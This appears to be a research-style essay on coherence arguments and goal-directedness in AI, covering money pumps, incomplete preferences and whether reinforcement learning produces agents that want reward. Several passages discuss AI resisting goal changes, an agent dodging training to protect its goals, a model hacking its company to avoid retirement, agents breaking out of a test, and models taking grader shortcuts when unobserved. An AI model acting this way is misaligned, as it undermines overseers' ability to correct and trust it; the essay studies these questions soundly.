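The score depends on the observer's choices, but anyone who chooses the same goal and the same model of mistakes will give the mouse 0.19. Observers can also test competing goals on behaviour they haven't seen. If the delivery robot keeps avoiding noisy streets in unfamiliar towns, even when this makes its trips longer, then avoiding noise predicts its behaviour better than fast delivery does. A goal nobody has considered might predict it better still.

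## Whether having goals requires avoiding dominated strategies

An agent that follows a dominated strategy gives up something it could have kept without losing anything else. Several writers on AI safety have argued that a sufficiently capable agent would stop following such strategies, and that an agent that never follows them must act as if it were maximising a single consistent measure of what it wants. If they are right, following a dominated strategy suggests that an agent has no consistent goal.

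In this debate, one strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The delivery robot's long route is dominated if the robot cares only about speed, but not if it also cares about quiet. So a rival strategy that earns more of the training reward doesn't necessarily dominate the agent's, because it may be worse in some respect the agent cares about.

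### Paying to go round in a circle

Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* introduces the argument with slices of pizza. Suppose an agent prefers pineapple to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion, and will pay 1 cent to swap its slice for one it prefers. It starts with mushroom and swaps to pineapple, then to onion, then back to mushroom. It ends with the kind of slice it started with, but 3 cents poorer. A trader who repeated this a hundred times would collect $3. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. The agent would have done better to keep its original slice and make no trades, so its strategy is dominated.

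Any fixed ranking of the toppings prevents this loss. There are six strict rankings, and the argument gives no reason to choose one over another.

Arbital describes this case as one of a large family of "coherence theorems" about how to choose consistently. The usual standard of consistency is expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as

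EU(A) = Σ P(o|A) × U(o)

Here U(o) is the utility of outcome o, a number measuring how good it is, and P(o|A) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does A. If having an umbrella has a utility of 8 in rain and 4 in sunshine, and the probability of rain is one half, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 6.

One argument about advanced AI has two premises: that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility, and that advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies. The conclusion is that advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility. From this, many writers infer that such AI will have recognisable goals and may resist attempts to change them.

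### What the theorems assume

The philosopher Elliott Thornley went through the theorems that people usually cite. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he argues that none of them proves the claim about dominated strategies. The best known, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, proves that an agent's preferences fit some utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness. For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
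- Transitivity. If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence. If the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when the same chance of getting Z instead is mixed into both.
- Continuity. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

The theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Connecting it to them requires showing that an agent that breaks an axiom will accept a losing series of trades. The pizza example shows this for transitivity, but it assumes that the agent judges each trade on its own and doesn't foresee where the series ends.

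The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, concerns dominated strategies. Its simplest form assumes that there are finitely many possible circumstances, observations and actions, that each action has a known payoff in each circumstance, and that the agent may choose at random. A policy is then undominated exactly when it maximises expected payoff for some assignment of positive probabilities to all the circumstances.

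For example, suppose someone has to choose what to take on a walk without seeing a forecast:

| Choice | Payoff in rain | Payoff in sunshine |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 8 | 4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Thin hat | 3 | 6 |

Neither the umbrella nor taking nothing dominates the hat by itself, but choosing between them with a coin toss gives an average of 4 in rain and 7 in sunshine, which is better than the hat in both. The theorem therefore implies that no probability of rain makes the hat the best choice. A direct calculation confirms this. Taking nothing beats the hat if the probability of rain is below 4/7, and the umbrella beats it if the probability is above 2/7, so at least one of them is always better.

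Because the hat is dominated, no belief about the weather can justify taking it, given these payoffs. Someone who takes it might like how it looks, wrongly think it is waterproof, or have chosen badly, and we can't tell which from the theorem alone.

It also can't show that the walker has a utility function, because the table supplies the payoffs in advance. Thornley points out that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences over actions in each set of circumstances. The theorem derives probabilities for an agent whose preferences are already given.

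The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives another argument for expected utility, which is that an adequate decision rule should consider every outcome an act might have and give more weight to the more likely ones. This argument is about how a rational agent should choose, and a trained network may not choose that way.

### Options that an agent cannot rank

Thornley doubts completeness more than any other axiom. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) observe in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that people often find two goods impossible to compare. In Thornley's example, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference, they have what he calls a preferential gap.

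A gap in an agent's preferences seems to make a money pump possible. Suppose the agent can take the egg with a dollar now, or move on to a choice between the album and the egg alone. It may move on, since it doesn't prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. It may then take the egg alone, since it doesn't prefer the album to the egg. In that case it ends up with only the egg, when it could have had the egg and the dollar.

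The agent's preferences don't require it to do this. Thornley proposes the rule that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, after turning down the egg with the dollar, the agent must take the album, which it is happy to do. He proves that the rule protects the agent from every money pump of this kind and never requires it to act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows all the offers in advance, and can predict its own later choices.

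An agent that follows this rule avoids dominated strategies without having a single utility function. Its choice between the album and the egg depends on what it turned down earlier, so a network could follow the rule only if it had a memory or an input that recorded past offers. Thornley adds that the leading money-pump arguments for the other three axioms, in a 2022 book by Johan Gustafsson, rely on completeness, so they don't apply to such an agent.

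Defenders of the coherence argument reply that agents with gaps in their preferences could still gain by committing in advance. Suppose an agent is equally likely to hold the egg and be offered the album, or to hold the album and be offered the egg with a dollar. If it refuses every swap that it doesn't strictly prefer, it has an equal chance of ending up with the egg or the album. If it commits to accepting both swaps, it has an equal chance of ending up with the album or the egg with a dollar, which is better. After enough commitments like this, the agent might act as if it had ranked all its options.

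Thornley answers that this reply is an objection to only one way of choosing, in which the agent refuses any swap that isn't a clear improvement. An agent that plans ahead can accept both swaps when doing so leaves it better off, and leave the egg and the album unranked the rest of the time. This answer seems right for agents that foresee their choices. Agents that can't may follow a dominated strategy because of poor foresight, and Thornley notes that their preferences then need not be defective.

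### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 to the last step of the argument, from expected utility to goals. He argued that an agent that maximises expected utility may still have no goal in the ordinary sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates his reasoning that, because every behaviour maximises some utility function, including behaviour that is not goal-directed, maximising a utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed.

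Shah's utility function, like the reward in the first section, is built from the agent's policy. It gives 1 for each action the agent would take and 0 for any other. Because it depends on the whole history, it also covers agents with memory. If episodes can end early, an agent whose policy is to quit at once might get more utility by deviating once and then collecting 1 at every later step. Giving 0 at every step after the first deviation fixes this.

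By this standard, a robot that twitches forever maximises utility perfectly, and nobody can exploit it because it would never pay for anything. Shah accepts that people would probably never build such a robot as an advanced AI, but that is a fact about people and doesn't follow from the theorems.

Some of Shah's critics think he answered a claim that nobody had made. They read the original argument as starting with an agent that has goals and concluding that it should maximise expected utility. Shah agrees that the theorems describe how an agent with goals should reason. But on this reading, they don't imply that an agent loses its goals when it reasons badly. For example, a person who pays 3 cents to get their own pizza back has made a mistake, but may still want the best slice.

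Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) examines what coherence could mean for behaviour over time. Suppose a traveller pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, and back to San Francisco. They have wasted $150 if they care only about which city they are in, but if they care about the journey, they may have bought a pleasant round trip.

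Ngo argues that requiring utility to depend only on the present state of the world excludes reasonable goals. For example, someone may want at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years, and the state of the world at any one moment may not show whether that has happened. A traveller also never returns to exactly the same state, since they are older and remember the trip. The looping agent in the grid puzzle raised the same difficulty, because its memory may have changed by the time it returned to the square. Ngo later added that he was no longer confident that his two definitions of coherence were useful, but he stood by the post's overall argument.

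One reply to Ngo is to treat histories as the same outcome if nobody is likely to care about the difference between them. No utility function could then reward one exact pattern of a robot's twitches over another, so coherence would again rule out some behaviour. But the theorems don't determine which differences matter, so we have to decide that ourselves.

### Restricting what utility may depend on

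John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) take a similar approach in *A simple toy coherence theorem*. They consider a deterministic task in which only the state at a fixed final time has value. The value of an earlier state is the best final value that the agent can still reach from it:

V(s, t) = max V(s′, t+1)

where the maximum covers every state s′ that the agent can move to next. A policy is optimal if it always moves to a state with the highest such value.

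Suppose an agent can move between any two of three rooms at each step, and its policy is to stay wherever it is. If this policy is optimal, room A must be worth at least as much as room B, because the agent could move from A to B but stays. The same reasoning applies in the other direction and to every other pair of rooms. The policy is therefore optimal only if all three rooms are equally valuable, in which case every policy is optimal.

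Wentworth and Lorell prove a general version without using a trader or a money pump. If a policy sometimes chooses one final state over another and sometimes the reverse when both are available, it can be optimal only if the two have equal values. If a chain of such reversals connects all the final states, the policy can be optimal only if they all have equal values. Otherwise, it can also be optimal for some unequal values.

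The theorem is nontrivial because it assumes that only the final state earns a reward. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that if earlier steps could also earn rewards, any policy would be optimal for some set of rewards. When only the final state is rewarded, a loop isn't incoherent if the agent still arrives on time, because the detour doesn't reduce its reward. The plans inside the Sokoban network seemed to leave out the penalty for each step, which would fit an agent whose goals concern only the final state.

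The result also depends on what counts as a state. Critics of the theorem describe an agent that goes to one prize room when it enters a building by the front door and to another when it enters by the side door. If it can reach both rooms each time, its policy looks inconsistent. But if the final state records which door it used, the policy may be optimal for an agent that wants to have walked straight ahead. An observer also has to know what the agent would do from several starting points. Someone who only sees it start in room A and stay there could conclude that it wants to be in room A.

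Wentworth and Lorell expect the theorem to extend to policies that are only nearly optimal. A reversal would then show that two states differ in value by at most some small amount, ε. With ten final states and nine reversals linking them in a chain, the best and worst could still differ by up to 9ε. Longer chains allow larger differences, so an agent that makes a long chain of small mistakes could still have a real goal. They also note that the proof fails if the agent can't see the full state, as is usual for a card player or a robot.

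### Pressure towards goals

Even if coherence doesn't logically require goals, it might make them more likely. Grace (2021) defends this weaker claim against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, published by AI Impacts. She accepts that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, but still treats coherence arguments as a source of pressure on agents. For example, an agent that notices it is losing resources by trading in circles has a reason to change.

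The strength of this pressure depends on whether anything detects the losses and corrects them. Some critics doubt that the pressure has shaped current systems much. One asks whether anyone expects Claude Sonnet 4.5, a capable Anthropic model from 2025, to hack into the company to prevent its own retirement.

In 2026, a defender of the coherence argument replied to Shah that training that grades an agent on later outcomes will penalise strategies that run in circles, as well as any utility function that rewards circular histories. The defender cited that year's attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents broke out of a test, and argued that agents with arbitrary, inconsistent preferences could not have carried it out.

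Others answered that this makes the argument depend on a separate premise, that the agent cares about outcomes. They accept that training on verifiable results is a good reason to expect future systems to care about outcomes. But then the evidence for goals comes from facts about training, and the theorems only help work out what an agent with goals would do.

The Sokoban network's loops suggest a limit to this pressure. Its training penalised every step, as the defender's argument requires, yet cheap circles survived.

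### A chess novice and a thermostat

A beginner at chess may badly want to win and still leave her queen where a bishop can take it. A policy that moved the queen to safety and otherwise played as she does would dominate hers. If someone points out the threat, she asks to take the move back. If the rules change so that the first player to lose every piece wins, she starts giving pieces away. Her moves change with what counts as winning, which is good evidence that she has a goal, and her mistakes come from limited skill.

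A thermostat can avoid being dominated even if it has no goal. Suppose a controller earns 1 for each minute that a room stays between 19 and 21 degrees, and can only turn a heater on or off. If a thermostat keeps the room in that range all the time, no policy can dominate it in that room. A goal still seems unnecessary, because a one-line rule about switching the heater predicts everything the thermostat does. If someone puts a candle under its sensor, the thermostat will leave the heater off while the room freezes, but this failure doesn't prove that it has no goal, since a person who could see only the same sensor reading would make the same mistake.

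Dennett's test, whether attributing goals to a system helps to predict it, applies to both cases. In what he called the intentional stance, an observer assigns the system beliefs and desires and predicts that it will do what makes sense given them. He distinguished this from predicting a system from its physical make-up (the physical stance) or from what its designers built it to do (the design stance). On this view, there is no sharp line between a thermostat and a system with real beliefs.

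The intentional stance can work well for an agent that plays dominated moves. Suppose the novice has 30 legal moves in a typical position, and an observer predicts that she will capture any undefended piece she can see and otherwise protect her own. If this identifies her move 50 per cent of the time, it is far more accurate than guessing, which would be right about 3 per cent of the time. The method can work even if she plays badly, as long as her moves suit her goal as she sees the board. KataGo's losses to ring attacks fit the same description, since its estimated chance of winning stayed high until just before the capture.

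Using a dominated strategy is weak evidence that an agent lacks a goal, unless the agent could easily have found a better strategy. Even then, as bounded optimality allows, the agent's whole program may be the best its machine can run. It would be stronger evidence if the agent repeatedly failed to make an obvious improvement that it knew about and could carry out.

### Whether training produces agents that want reward

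An agent may have a goal and still miss reward because reward isn't the goal it learned. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that this need not produce an agent that wants reward. Suppose training rewards an agent for leaving mazes. An agent that wants to reach exits and an agent that wants reward will both head for the exit, so training strengthens either tendency.

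Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed Turner's conclusion in a comment on the essay, though he granted that policies learned by reinforcement learning probably don't purely optimise anything. He argued that if an agent understands the world well, choosing actions because they lead to reward will tend to get more reward than just trying to complete the task, and that training favours whatever gets more reward. The two approaches would do equally well only if the reward matched the task perfectly, which rarely happens. For example, if human raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a correct one in 1 per cent of cases, a model that aims to please them will outscore an honest one in those cases.

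Turner answered that training can only use experience the agent actually has. In his example, an agent has earned a reward of 1 for getting raspberries and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that getting the blueberry would make it want blueberries instead, it can stay out of the maze, and training never changes it. The agent would keep missing 99 points of reward to protect its current goal.

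Another participant objected that an agent able to predict how training will change it should also be able to predict the reward of 100, and would go and get it. An agent that picks the plan with the highest predicted reward will enter the maze, but one that judges plans by values learned from raspberries may not. Turner's example also applies only to an agent that reasons about its own training. If an agent that doesn't do this wanders into the maze in one episode out of a thousand, it will reach the blueberry up to ten times in 10,000 episodes, and each time training will strongly reinforce what it did.

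On Christiano's view, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the best available reward should tend to close once the agent has experienced the higher reward. Berseth's results on deterministic Space Invaders suggest that this tendency can be weak, since the agent never learned to match its own best run. There is no reason to think that it was protecting another goal, so a persistent gap can come from poor optimisation, even in an agent with no attitude towards reward.

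The absence of a gap is just as hard to interpret, as the example of the coin at the end of the level showed. A better test would separate earning reward from completing the task and make sure the agent knows they differ. Researchers could ask a language model to solve a programming problem and tell it that the grader also accepts any program that prints a certain word. If the model's reasoning shows it understands the shortcut, and it still writes a real solution, that is evidence against reward being its goal. But earlier training may have penalised shortcuts, in which case a model that wants reward might avoid them too. To check, researchers could vary whether the model believes anyone will look at its program, and see whether it takes the shortcut when it believes only the automatic grader will.
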